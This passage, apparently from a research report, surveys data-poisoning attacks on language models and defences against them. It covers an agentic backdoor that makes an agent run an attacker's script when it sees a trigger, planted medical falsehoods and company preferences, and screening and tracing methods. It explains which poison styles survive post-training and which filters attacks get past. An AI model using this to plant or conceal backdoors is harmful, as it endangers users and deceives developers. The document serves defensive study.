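*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* studies a much more dangerous behavior than producing gibberish. When the trigger appears, the agent issues a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker. The attacker can change that script at any time without altering the model again.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The poison came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation, which an attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a target company's name, which could come up in that company's normal work.

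Every model then went through clean post-training, consisting of fine-tuning on general instructions and terminal commands, direct preference optimization on safety data, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table gives the average success rates after all three stages.

| Parameters | File path, 32 tries | File path, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
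| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

For the 32-try figures, the researchers gave the agent each request 32 times and counted a success if it issued the attacker's command at least once. This makes sense for an agent that many people use, because the attacker may get many chances and need only one to work. Most other studies count single attempts, so their success rates are comparable with the 50.9% figure rather than the 92.7%.

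With 32 tries per request, the rare-string backdoor went off at least once on only 10.5% of requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of setting it off on each try, the figure would have been about 44% (1 − 0.982^32), so a fairly small group of requests must have produced most of the successes.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the poison was written. Some documents stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. Others were transcripts of an agent responding to the trigger. At 4 billion parameters, with the file path as the trigger, the prose version succeeded on 92.7% of requests over 32 tries and the transcripts on 3.2%. The prose may have taught the models a fact they could apply in new situations, while the transcripts taught a pattern that clean training easily replaced.

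With less poison, the backdoor almost disappeared. When requests included the rare string, one 4-billion-parameter model trained with 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the text) issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, and on 0.07% of single attempts. With 250 documents, the success rate was zero in every run at all three model sizes. The 250-document result therefore can't be applied to an agent that has to keep a harmful behavior through post-training.

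These runs don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for such a backdoor. In single runs with the rare string, 50,000 poisoned documents gave 20.8% success over 32 tries in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The drop may mean that clean data diluted the poison, but chance has a very large effect here. Three otherwise identical 1.7-billion-parameter models with the file-path trigger had success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%.

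### False claims and preferences without a trigger

A false belief differs from a backdoor in that clean data may contradict it. Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a public pretraining dataset (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, a New York hospital system.

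In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the length in the gibberish experiment. An attacker might need far fewer if success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus, but a result stated only as a share can't show which matters. The amount of unpoisoned text on the same subject probably matters too. The study's supplement shows that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are common in The Pile, while the names of particular drugs are rare, so less text would contradict false claims about an obscure drug.

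The researchers who developed HALFLIFE planted a commercial preference in models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that they mixed short questions and answers favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, into the training data. They measured the effect by comparing the probability a model gave to a sentence favoring the chosen company with the probability it gave to the same sentence with the names swapped.

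Clean models with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the chosen company in 52.5% of comparisons. With 0.1% poisoned data, that rose to 71.5%. Clean fine-tuning then reduced it to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model after the same fine-tuning. The 1.3-billion-parameter models kept about 14% of the shift caused by the poison, while the 65-million-parameter models kept about 40%. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, the small differences after fine-tuning may be partly noise.

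The researchers did not design these runs to compare the effects of the amount of poisoned text and its share of the training data, but the results before fine-tuning suggest that the amount matters more. They trained larger models on more text, so the same share meant more poison. The 65-million-parameter models at a 0.01% poison rate and the 709-million-parameter models at 0.001% were both trained on somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, despite the tenfold difference in share.

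### Why larger models kept one kind of poison and lost the other

Larger models were more likely to keep the command backdoor through clean post-training, but they lost more of the planted preference. This may be because clean post-training data contradicts the preference more than it contradicts the backdoor. The data probably contains few file paths with the target company's name, so it does little to correct what the model learned about them. But it contains many ordinary questions, and learning to answer those in a balanced way could weaken a preference between two companies. Larger models may be better both at remembering a rare rule that nothing contradicts and at learning from new data that contradicts their earlier training.

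The measurements also differ. A command that appears even once in 32 tries counts as a full success. The preference score averages over many comparisons, so a bias that remains only on certain questions would barely change it. Two models with equally weak effects from poisoning could therefore get very different results.

The poisoned data also differed in style. For the command backdoor, a model generated hundreds of thousands of varied documents, whereas HALFLIFE repeated 40 hand-written questions and answers for each pair of companies. These questions and answers resemble the agent transcripts, whose effects also mostly did not survive post-training. But the transcripts still worked better in the largest model than in the smaller ones, so the style of the poison may explain why so little of the preference remained but not why larger models kept less of it.

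The most direct test would be to plant both behaviors, in equally varied prose, in the same series of models and give every model the same post-training. Until someone does that, a developer shouldn't assume that larger models are safer or more vulnerable in general.

### When clean training disables a backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that more clean pretraining slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and that the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Training aimed at the planted behavior weakened it much faster. They fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, without the trigger. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training cut it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

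Clean preference training also disabled Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoor, but their results show that setting a safe limit for each stage separately can be misleading. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples had no effect after clean direct preference optimization. When only the preference pairs were poisoned, at 1.5%, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time. But poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) together with 1% of the preference pairs raised the success rate to 100%. Anyone checking only the fine-tuning data would have dismissed those 22 examples as too few to matter.

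The batches reinforced each other because they used the same trigger. When the researchers gave the two attackers different triggers and put both in one prompt, the model's behavior mostly followed the trigger from the later stage. Two unconnected suppliers are unlikely to choose the same trigger, so the greater danger is probably one attacker with access to both stages, perhaps through a vendor that sells both written answers and comparisons.

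Preference training barely affected the command backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate over 32 tries on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% before preference training and 91.3% after. The preference pairs came from the same public Anthropic dataset that Sanderson and colleagues had used. That dataset trains models to respond safely to harmful requests, the behavior Sanderson's backdoor switched off, and has little to do with terminal commands.

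Clean training therefore seems to remove a backdoor mainly when it gives the model practice in the behavior the attacker changed. This explanation is tentative because the experiments also differed in when the researchers planted the backdoor and how much poison they used. If it is right, a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't be sure of choosing clean data that will remove it.

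### What is untested at the size of leading models

The 13-billion-parameter models in the gibberish experiment were trained on about a fortieth as much text as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the 250 documents would make up about 0.000004%. No published experiment shows whether they would still work in a corpus that large. The fitted trend for pretraining shows no effect of dataset size, but it was fitted to results from models far smaller than today's best.

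Poisoning experiments on agents have only covered models with up to 4 billion parameters. The researchers who built the command backdoor expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, based on a trend across three model sizes. They left out midtraining, a phase after the main pretraining in which many developers give extra weight to high-quality text, and used only 200 tasks for reinforcement learning. Their agent also had only to reproduce a fixed command. Nobody has shown that poisoned web text can make an agent write a different hidden flaw into each program it edits, in a way that survives post-training.

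Fine-tuning experiments have used larger models. Muhamed and colleagues planted a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model, through a commercial fine-tuning service. But they added poison to a finished model, as an ordinary customer could. A leading lab would mix a vendor's examples with other suppliers' data in a much longer process, then put the model through further rounds of training. A lab could test poisoning under these conditions by using a poisoned copy of its own post-training data, which would cost far less than repeating the pretraining of a leading model.

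## The case for screening data before training

Screening aims to keep a model from learning a planted behavior. Its main advantage is that it can catch an attack before the developer has paid for a training run, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer*. Repairing the model afterwards is less certain, since training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

A developer can also screen data before anyone has seen the model misbehave. In the invented coding assistant case, the developer could check supplier D's 20,000 examples on the day they arrive, when it still knows who sent them and can refuse the delivery or ask D to explain it. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) suggests screening newly collected data for agents in this way, before a lab merges it into a larger mixture.

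Vendors could screen data too. Gao, Peng and colleagues argue in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* that a vendor needs to clean a dataset only once, however many customers buy it, whereas every customer would have to test its own model separately. A vendor is also closer to the annotators and more likely to find out who wrote a suspicious example.

The case for screening before training depends on filters that can recognize poisoned data without discarding too much clean data. Some filters also require the developer to train a small model on the suspect data first, which adds an expense but costs less than a full training run.

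### Patterns in a model's internal vectors

At each layer, a neural network turns an input into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search those vectors for traces of poison. Their method is for classifiers, models that assign a label such as "bird" to an image. The developer trains a classifier on the suspect data and then, for each label, takes these steps:

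1. Record the vector R(xᵢ) that a late layer produces for each example xᵢ with that label.
2. Subtract the average vector, R̄, from each of them, so that the points are centered on zero.
3. Find the direction v along which the centered vectors vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the centered vectors as its rows.
4. Score each example as τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the center along v.
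5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

A shared trigger stands out because the classifier has learned to rely on it. Pictures of birds differ in many unrelated ways, but a trigger that always appears with the label "bird" pushes every poisoned picture's vector in the same direction.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. Of 100 pictures labeled "bird", 95 are real birds scattered around (0, 0) with a variance of 1 in each direction, and five are planes with the trigger, scattered around (10, 0). The gap between the groups raises the variance of the first number to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75, so v points along the first axis. The average of all 100 vectors is (0.5, 0). A typical poisoned picture then scores about (10 − 0.5)² ≈ 90, and a typical clean one about 1.

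Tran and colleagues tested the method on a dataset with 5,000 images per label. Adding 250 poisoned images to one label made the classifier misclassify about 90% of triggered test images. After screening and retraining, the error rate on those images was within 1% of a clean classifier's. The same calculation failed on the raw pixels, which shows that the method depends heavily on the classifier amplifying the trigger.

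The method becomes less reliable as poison gets rarer. Tran and colleagues prove that it can separate the two groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the μ terms are the groups' average vectors, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group, and ε is the poisoned share. At 5% poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At the 0.25% in the five-supplier case, the figure is 49σ. Screening D's delivery alone raises the share to 1.25% and lowers the distance to 22σ, a good reason to screen deliveries before mixing them. The condition guarantees success but isn't strictly necessary, so the method may work at smaller distances. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an image attack for which it found no poison in most tests.

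Activation clustering uses the same kind of vectors. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take the last hidden layer's vectors for one label, compress each to ten numbers and split them into two groups of similar vectors. A real bird and a plane with the trigger should produce different vectors, because the classifier uses different features to label each one "bird".

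The algorithm always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the developer has to judge whether either group is poisoned. In the researchers' tests, clean data split fairly evenly. The most uneven split was 70% to 30%, so a group much smaller than 30% is suspicious. A slower but more reliable check is to train a new classifier without the suspicious group, then use it to label that group. It usually gives clean examples their original label and poisoned examples a different one.

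In one test, the researchers added a made-up signature to positive movie reviews and labeled them negative, so that they made up 10% of the reviews labeled negative. Clustering separated all the altered reviews from the genuine negative ones.

Chatbot training data has no labels like "bird", so these methods need adapting. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the first method to models of code. Draganov and colleagues instead took their vectors from a general-purpose model that represents the meaning of a text. This avoids a trial run, but that model was never trained on the poisoned data, so nothing has trained it to amplify the trigger.

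### Tests on the text itself

Word-frequency tests look for words that are suspiciously common in one part of the data. For labeled data, *BITE* (2022) gives this measure of how strongly a word w goes with a label:

z(w) = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / f)

Here f is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those examples with the label, and p₀ is the label's share of the whole dataset. If half of all reviews are negative and a word appears in 50 reviews, all of them negative, its score is 0.5 / √(0.25 / 50), or about 7. If only 27 of the 50 were negative, the score would be about 0.6. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) proposes filtering training data with such scores, calculated for both words and sentence structures.

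Draganov and colleagues filtered unlabeled chatbot data by comparing each word's frequency with its frequency in a reference dataset. On a standard backdoor dataset with a made-up word as the trigger, the filter flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones, but it also flagged 3.6% of a separate, entirely clean dataset. The file path in supplier D's examples would be harder to spot, because clean coding data contains many paths that a reference dataset lacks.

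Perplexity tests look for words that don't fit their surroundings. The best known is ONION, which *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) explains. A language model computes the perplexity of the full text, p₀, and the perplexity of the text without its i-th word, pᵢ. A large drop, p₀ − pᵢ, suggests that someone inserted the word. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) flags the whole example if removing a word changes the perplexity by a large amount.

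Evidence is mixed on whether perplexity filters stop attacks that use rare words as triggers in language models. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, consider such triggers vulnerable to these filters. But when Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, tried the perplexity filter ONION on 16 combinations of dataset and attack, the attack success rate stayed above 80% in 11 of them, including three of the four with rare-word triggers. ONION also made the models noticeably worse at answering ordinary questions. Some poison contains no odd word for a filter to find. The attack in *PoisonForge* has no trigger beyond the type of task, such as writing a poem, and needed only ten poisoned examples alongside 1,000 clean ones.

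A language model can also review examples for their meaning. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples, list suspicious themes and remove every example that matched one. On the made-up-word dataset, it flagged all of the poison and 6.0% of the clean examples. Flagging these clean examples was somewhat reasonable, because they had objectionable content even though they lacked the trigger. On the clean dataset, it flagged 7.8% of examples.

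That poison consisted of openly harmful answers. Reviewers can do far worse when the planted behavior resembles normal work, as the guardrail models did in Boisvert and colleagues' tests. Draganov and colleagues designed their Phantom Transfer attack to get past both word-frequency and language-model filters.

### Signals from the training process

Another group of filters ignores how an example reads and measures what it would do to the model. A gradient describes how training on an example would change the model's parameters. GradSentry, the filter that Zhao and colleagues propose, computes one for each example, using the model as it is before fine-tuning:

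1. Compute the gradient for the model's output layer, which turns internal vectors into predictions of the next token. The gradient is a large matrix, and GradSentry keeps only the first eighth of its rows and columns to save time.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values of that matrix. They measure how strongly the change points in each of 16 separate directions.
3. Divide each value by their sum to get the shares p₁ to p₁₆.
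4. Calculate the spectral entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.

The entropy H is 0 if the whole change points in one direction and 1 if it spreads evenly over all 16. If one direction has 85% of the change and each of the others has 1%, H is about 0.30. GradSentry flags examples with high entropy. It sets the cutoff at the dip between two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there aren't two clear peaks.

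Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on a 7-billion-parameter model, using four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 10% of the data poisoned. It caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the attack success rate fell to zero. It also caught every poisoned example at poison rates from 1% to 90%, whereas two other filters that rely on clustering did badly once most of the data was poisoned. On clean datasets, GradSentry kept 97.2% of examples on average, but only 89.4% on WebQA, the hardest dataset.

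The researchers' explanation is that a poisoned example has to teach the trigger while preserving the ordinary task, which spreads the change over more directions. But GradSentry may also have partly measured answer length. All the poisoned answers in the tests contained the same phrase telling the user to click a malicious link, while honest answers in such datasets are usually only a few words long. Longer answers can spread the gradient over more directions because it is a sum with one term per token. If GradSentry did partly measure length, it would do worse on data with honest answers of many lengths. Reddy and colleagues point out that it targets backdoors with an explicit trigger and a fixed response.

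GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or roughly 30 to 80 minutes for the 100,000 examples in the invented case. Gao and colleagues' filter, Telltale, needs a full trial training run. It records the model's error on each example throughout training and converts the later part of each record into a set of frequencies, as an audio program does with sound. It then flags the examples that don't belong to any large group. In tests that included images, audio and text, it caught at least 95.5% of the poisoned examples and flagged at most 0.61% of the clean ones.

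Reddy and colleagues collected 43,469 unsafe responses and removed the 20% of a training set whose gradients most resembled those of the unsafe responses. They computed the gradients with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, so scoring all 939,343 examples took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. Automated jailbreak attempts on one of the models they then trained, a Qwen model, succeeded 37% of the time, down from 47.7% without filtering. When they instead removed the 20% that a language model rated least safe, 47.3% of attempts succeeded.

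The experiment shows that gradient filters can handle large datasets and find harmful effects that a reader misses. It doesn't show that they can find an attacker's work, because nobody had poisoned the data it used. The developer also has to know what kind of harm to look for. A collection of unsafe chat responses might not help with finding D's file path and command.

### Rewriting the data

A developer can also try to neutralize poison without finding it. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, have a language model rewrite every example before training. Their system retrieves the three texts most similar to each example from a collection of harmless ones. It gives these to the rewriting model, with instructions to treat the training example as if an attacker had tampered with it and to rephrase it safely. The developer then trains only on the new versions. Rewriting may remove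 the trigger, soften the harmful content, or both.

Halloran and Bhatt tested five backdoors on four models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average attack success rates, where an attack succeeds if the model doesn't refuse a harmful request that contains the trigger.

| Treatment | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defense | 74.6% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% |
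| Rewriting with the instruction alone | 40.2% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| CleanGen, which filters the finished model's output | 49.0% |
| CROW, which changes the training method | 68.6% |

Rewriting therefore helped a lot but left nearly a third of attacks working, and on the larger Llama model the figure was 44.6%.

The harmless examples helped more against poison without a trigger. After training on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, the larger Llama model complied with 72.0% of harmful requests, up from 2.1% before training. Rewriting with harmless examples cut this to 33.4%, while plain paraphrasing did not help (73.3%).

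In the backdoor tests, half of the 800 training examples were poisoned, far more than a supplier could usually get into a large mixture. A lower rate might favor the defense, though these tests can't confirm that. Rewriting treats each example separately, so it should be no less likely to neutralize any given poisoned example, and those it misses might be too few to plant a backdoor.

Rewriting the 800 examples took just over a minute on one graphics processor, so 100,000 similar ones would take about two and a half hours. In a separate test on a general instruction dataset, rewriting didn't lower the models' average scores on seven standard benchmarks. Rewriting is riskier for code and agent traces, where a small change in wording can break a command. A rewriting model would probably also keep D's file path, because the user's request may make no sense without it.

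Rewriting does not give an investigator a list of suspects, and a developer that discards the originals may also destroy the evidence against the supplier.

### What each method assumes

| Method | Poison rate | Trigger or behavior | Reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Needs an upper limit on the poison count | Poison shares a label and shifts vectors the same way | None |
| Activation clustering | Usually assumes poison is the smaller group | Poison gets its label for a different reason | Optional clean data, to set the cutoff |
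| Word frequency | Trigger must recur often enough to stand out | Unusual or lopsided words | Ordinary data, if there are no labels |
| Perplexity | No particular rate | Trigger makes the text less fluent | None, but needs a language model |
| Language-model review | No particular rate | Poison looks suspicious to a reader | None |
| GradSentry | Tested from 1% to 90% | Explicit trigger and fixed response | None |
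| Telltale | No particular rate | Model learns poison differently from clean data | None |
| Gradient similarity (Reddy and colleagues) | Developer chooses the share to remove | Resembles a known kind of harm | Harmful examples |
| Rewriting (Halloran and Bhatt) | Tested at 2% and 50% | Rewording removes the trigger or the harm | Harmless examples |

The need for reference data is awkward for a developer that suspects its suppliers, because the reference data usually comes from a supplier too.

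### What a list of flags is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The five suppliers delivered 250 poisoned and 99,750 clean examples. The detector would flag 225 of the poisoned examples (0.90 × 250) and about 4,988 of the clean ones (0.05 × 99,750), so only about 4% of its 5,213 flags would be right. At the 10% poison rate common in published tests, 67% of the same detector's flags would be right.

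The next table applies measured error rates to the five-supplier case. The results are optimistic because most of the tests used poison that was more obvious than D's.

| Detector | Poison caught | Clean examples flagged | Flags in the invented case | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model review (Draganov and colleagues) | 100% | 7.8% | 8,031 | 3% |
| Word frequency (Draganov and colleagues) | 100% | 3.6% | 3,841 | 7% |
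| GradSentry, error rate on WebQA | 100% | 10.64% | 10,863 | 2% |
| GradSentry, error rate on FreebaseQA | 100% | 0.06% | 310 | 81% |
| Telltale, worst reported rates | 95.5% | 0.61% | 847 | 28% |

The two GradSentry rows show that the rate of false alarms depends heavily on the unpoisoned data. Developers should therefore measure a filter's false alarms on their own data before relying on the filter.

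The developer can tell little from the number of flagged examples about whether an attack took place. Without any poison, the 90% detector would flag about 5,000 examples instead of 5,213. The developer could count flags by supplier, but these counts may differ even among honest suppliers.

Deleting everything on the list is the simplest response. It also removes 5% of the clean data, which may be acceptable for cheap web text but less so for expert work the developer has paid for. The 25 poisoned examples left in the training set could still be enough to teach the model an easy behavior. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning results gives an attack success rate of about 66% for 25 poisoned examples in a dataset of this size. Rewriting the flagged examples instead of deleting them would keep more of the useful material, but the same 25 would remain.

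Human reviewers could feasibly check a list this long. At two minutes per example, reviewing 5,213 flags would take about 174 hours, compared with more than 3,300 for the whole dataset. A random sample of 100 flags would have a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned example, but the reviewer might not recognize it, because one ordinary-looking path and one command don't reveal much on their own.

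Looking for what the flagged examples have in common should work better. In Chen and colleagues' movie test, an automatic summary of the small group's vocabulary included the attacker's signature, along with words like "good" and "fun" that are odd in negative reviews. In the invented case, D's path would appear in at least 4% of the flagged examples, and the false alarms probably have much less in common. The developer could then search the full dataset for the path and find the 25 examples the detector missed.

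A second detector can also shorten the list. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both detectors would flag about 450 examples, and 45% of those would be poisoned. Real detectors are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because both can flag the same unusual but clean example. So combining a word-frequency test with a gradient filter probably helps more than combining two gradient filters.

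Whatever the developer does with the flagged examples, it should keep the originals with their scores and suppliers' names. If a customer later reports a dangerous command, an investigator could search those 5,213 examples first.

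## The case for tracing a behavior back to training examples

Some poison will get past any filter. In the invented coding assistant case, a detector that caught 90% of supplier D's examples would still leave 25 of them in the training set. After such a miss, data attribution can start from a harmful response the model has given.

Supporters consider tracing easier than screening. A screener has to look for every kind of oddity in 100,000 examples without knowing whether anyone has attacked. Once a customer reports that the assistant ran a dangerous command, the developer can look for the examples that taught the model to connect that prompt with that response. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Poison Forensics* that filters have to work before the planted behavior appears, which is why stronger attacks keep getting past them.

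Tracing also covers tampering that happens after screening, for example when an intruder breaks into the server that holds the approved data. It may deter attackers too, because a single successful trace can expose them, whereas someone who fails to get past a filter can try again. Deterrence probably works better on a vendor with a contract and a reputation than on someone who posts anonymous comments.

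Tracing can begin only after somebody notices the harm. Mistakes also do more damage than they do in screening, since a false alarm may lead to an accusation against an honest supplier. Shan and colleagues therefore make high precision their first requirement and are willing to wait hours for a result.

### What the model would have done without an example

The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is to delete it, train the model again and see whether the harmful response becomes less likely. For the five suppliers' data, this would take 100,000 training runs, and more to average out the randomness of training. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the answer from the finished model instead:

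influence(x_tr, x_te) = g_teᵀ H⁻¹ g_tr

- x_te is the query, meaning the prompt and the harmful response under investigation.
- x_tr is one training example.
- g_te is the gradient of the model's loss on the query. The loss is low when the model considers the response likely, and the gradient lists how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly.
- g_tr is the same list for the training example.
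- H is the Hessian, a square matrix that describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of that matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number.

The gradient g_tr gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. Multiplying by H⁻¹ estimates how far the parameters move, given that the other examples pull on them too. Multiplying by g_te converts that movement into a change in the loss on the query. A positive score means removing the example would make the harmful response less likely. The full estimate also divides by the number of training examples, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

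A model with only two parameters shows why the Hessian matters. Suppose the first parameter controls how readily the assistant runs any command, and the second controls how it reacts to D's file path. The query's gradient is (3, 1). An ordinary example from supplier B has the gradient (2, 0), and a poisoned example from D has (1, 2). Multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding the results gives:

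- B's example: 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6
- D's example: 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5

The innocent example comes out on top. But thousands of other examples also teach the assistant when to run commands, so the loss curves sharply along the first parameter. If the curvature is 10 there and 1 along the second parameter, H⁻¹ multiplies the first term by 0.1 and leaves the second alone:

- B's example: 3 × 0.1 × 2 + 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.6
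- D's example: 3 × 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × 2 = 2.3

D's example now ranks first. Removing B's would hardly matter, because so many others teach the same thing.

TracIn, a method from 2020, leaves out the Hessian and follows the course of training instead. It adds up gradient products over the checkpoints saved along the way:

TracIn(x_tr, x_te) = Σₜ ηₜ gₜ(x_te)ᵀ gₜ(x_tr)

Here t runs over the checkpoints, gₜ is a gradient at checkpoint t, and ηₜ is the learning rate there. A training step on x_tr moves the parameters by ηₜ times the gradient of the loss on x_tr, in the direction that lowers that loss. This lowers the loss on the query by roughly ηₜ times the dot product of the two gradients. D's example has a dot product of 5, so at a learning rate of 0.01, one step on it would lower the query's loss by about 0.05.

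Measuring a training example's influence at several checkpoints can reveal effects that don't show up in the final model. By the end of training, a model may have learned a poisoned example so well that the example's gradient is close to zero, even though it strongly influenced the model earlier.

### Compressing the gradients

Influence functions have a simple formula but take a great deal of computation. A model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion numbers in each gradient and 49 quintillion in its Hessian. When Shan and colleagues tried an influence function on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

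TRAK, LoGRA and LoRIF make the calculation practical by shrinking the gradients. All three use random projection, which multiplies a long vector by a matrix of random numbers to get a much shorter one. The dot products of the short vectors equal those of the long ones on average, so similar gradients still look similar.

TRAK projects the whole gradient as one long vector, but for a large model the random projection matrix takes up too much memory. LoGRA handles each layer separately. A layer's gradient is a grid of numbers, and LoGRA shrinks its rows and columns with two small random matrices. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the resulting grid further by approximating it as one column multiplied by one row.

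In OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient for each of the largest layers is a 4,096 by 11,008 grid of about 45 million numbers. LoGRA reduces this to a grid of 32 by 86 (2,752 numbers), and LoRIF keeps one column of 32 and one row of 86 (118 numbers).

LoRIF can also multiply two gradients without rebuilding the grids. It multiplies the two columns entry by entry and adds the results, does the same with the two rows, and then multiplies the two sums. If the query has the column (1, 2) and the row (3, 1), and a training example has the column (2, 1) and the row (1, 1), the product is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) × (3 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 16. Multiplying the full two-by-two grids entry by entry and adding the results also gives 16.

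LoGRA and LoRIF approximate the Hessian from the same compressed gradients, as GᵀG + λI. Each row of G is the compressed gradient of one training example, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Even with compression, the matrix for a single layer of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, can exceed 80 gigabytes at the more accurate settings. LoRIF keeps only the directions in which the training gradients vary most (256 per layer for OLMo 3).

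This process loses much of the gradient. In OLMo 3, one column and one row capture only about a third of the squared size of a typical compressed gradient. But the space saved allows a less aggressive projection, and the researchers found that this is the better use of storage. They judged quality with a tail-patch score, which measures how much more likely a query's response becomes after the finished model trains for one more step on the examples ranked highest for that query.

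| Model | Method | Gradient storage | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds | 0.55% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | LoRIF, same projection | 81 GiB | 36 seconds | 0.50% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | LoRIF, gentler projection | 647 GiB | 470 seconds | 0.99% |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | LoGRA | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 seconds | 0.18% |
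| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | LoRIF, gentler projection | 1,335 GiB | 844 seconds | 0.39% |

Computing the training gradients is the slow part. It took about 70 hours on one H200 processor for the 2.2 million fine-tuning examples of OLMo 3, and up to 200 hours on two for the 3.8 million examples of Apertus. But the developer does this only once per model, and can then try many versions of a suspicious prompt with little further computation.

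These tests covered fine-tuning data. LoRIF truncated each OLMo 3 example to 1,024 tokens, so processing a 10-trillion-token pretraining corpus at the same speed would take at least 34 years on one processor, or about two weeks on 1,000. A large lab could afford that for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the cost would be much higher for a leading model.

LoRIF's rankings are useful but far from exact. In one test, the researchers trained GPT-2 small on 1,024 text passages, then retrained it without each of 50 passages in turn, repeating the process with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the true effects of removal, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA. The researchers also had a language model judge the top-ranked example for 1,000 ordinary questions to OLMo 3. It rated the example completely irrelevant in 17.8% of cases for LoRIF and 31.7% for LoGRA. An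 investigator should therefore read well beyond the first result. None of these queries involved a planted behavior.

For a single serious incident, a slower but more accurate method such as EK-FAC might be the better choice. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian without projecting the gradients, and recomputes the training gradients for every batch of queries. In tests on GPT-2 small, the researchers retrained the model on random halves of the data and compared the results with each method's predictions. The correlation was 0.39 for EK-FAC and at best 0.34 for LoRIF, but EK-FAC took 20 hours for 487 queries, while LoRIF took about five minutes.

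### A million examples in an hour

SimpleLoRIF, the gradient filter that Reddy and colleagues published in October 2026, approximates this calculation with much less compute and storage. It drops the Hessian and computes gradients for only the last four blocks of the network, which avoids most of the usual backward calculation. For each layer it uses, it stores 64 numbers per example instead of the 1,024 in the uncompressed grid.

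The researchers' dataset took an hour to process on eight H100 chips, or about 0.03 seconds of one chip's time per example. At that speed, the same hardware could process the five suppliers' 100,000 examples in under seven minutes. The calculation would take longer on a compromised model larger than the small one the researchers used.

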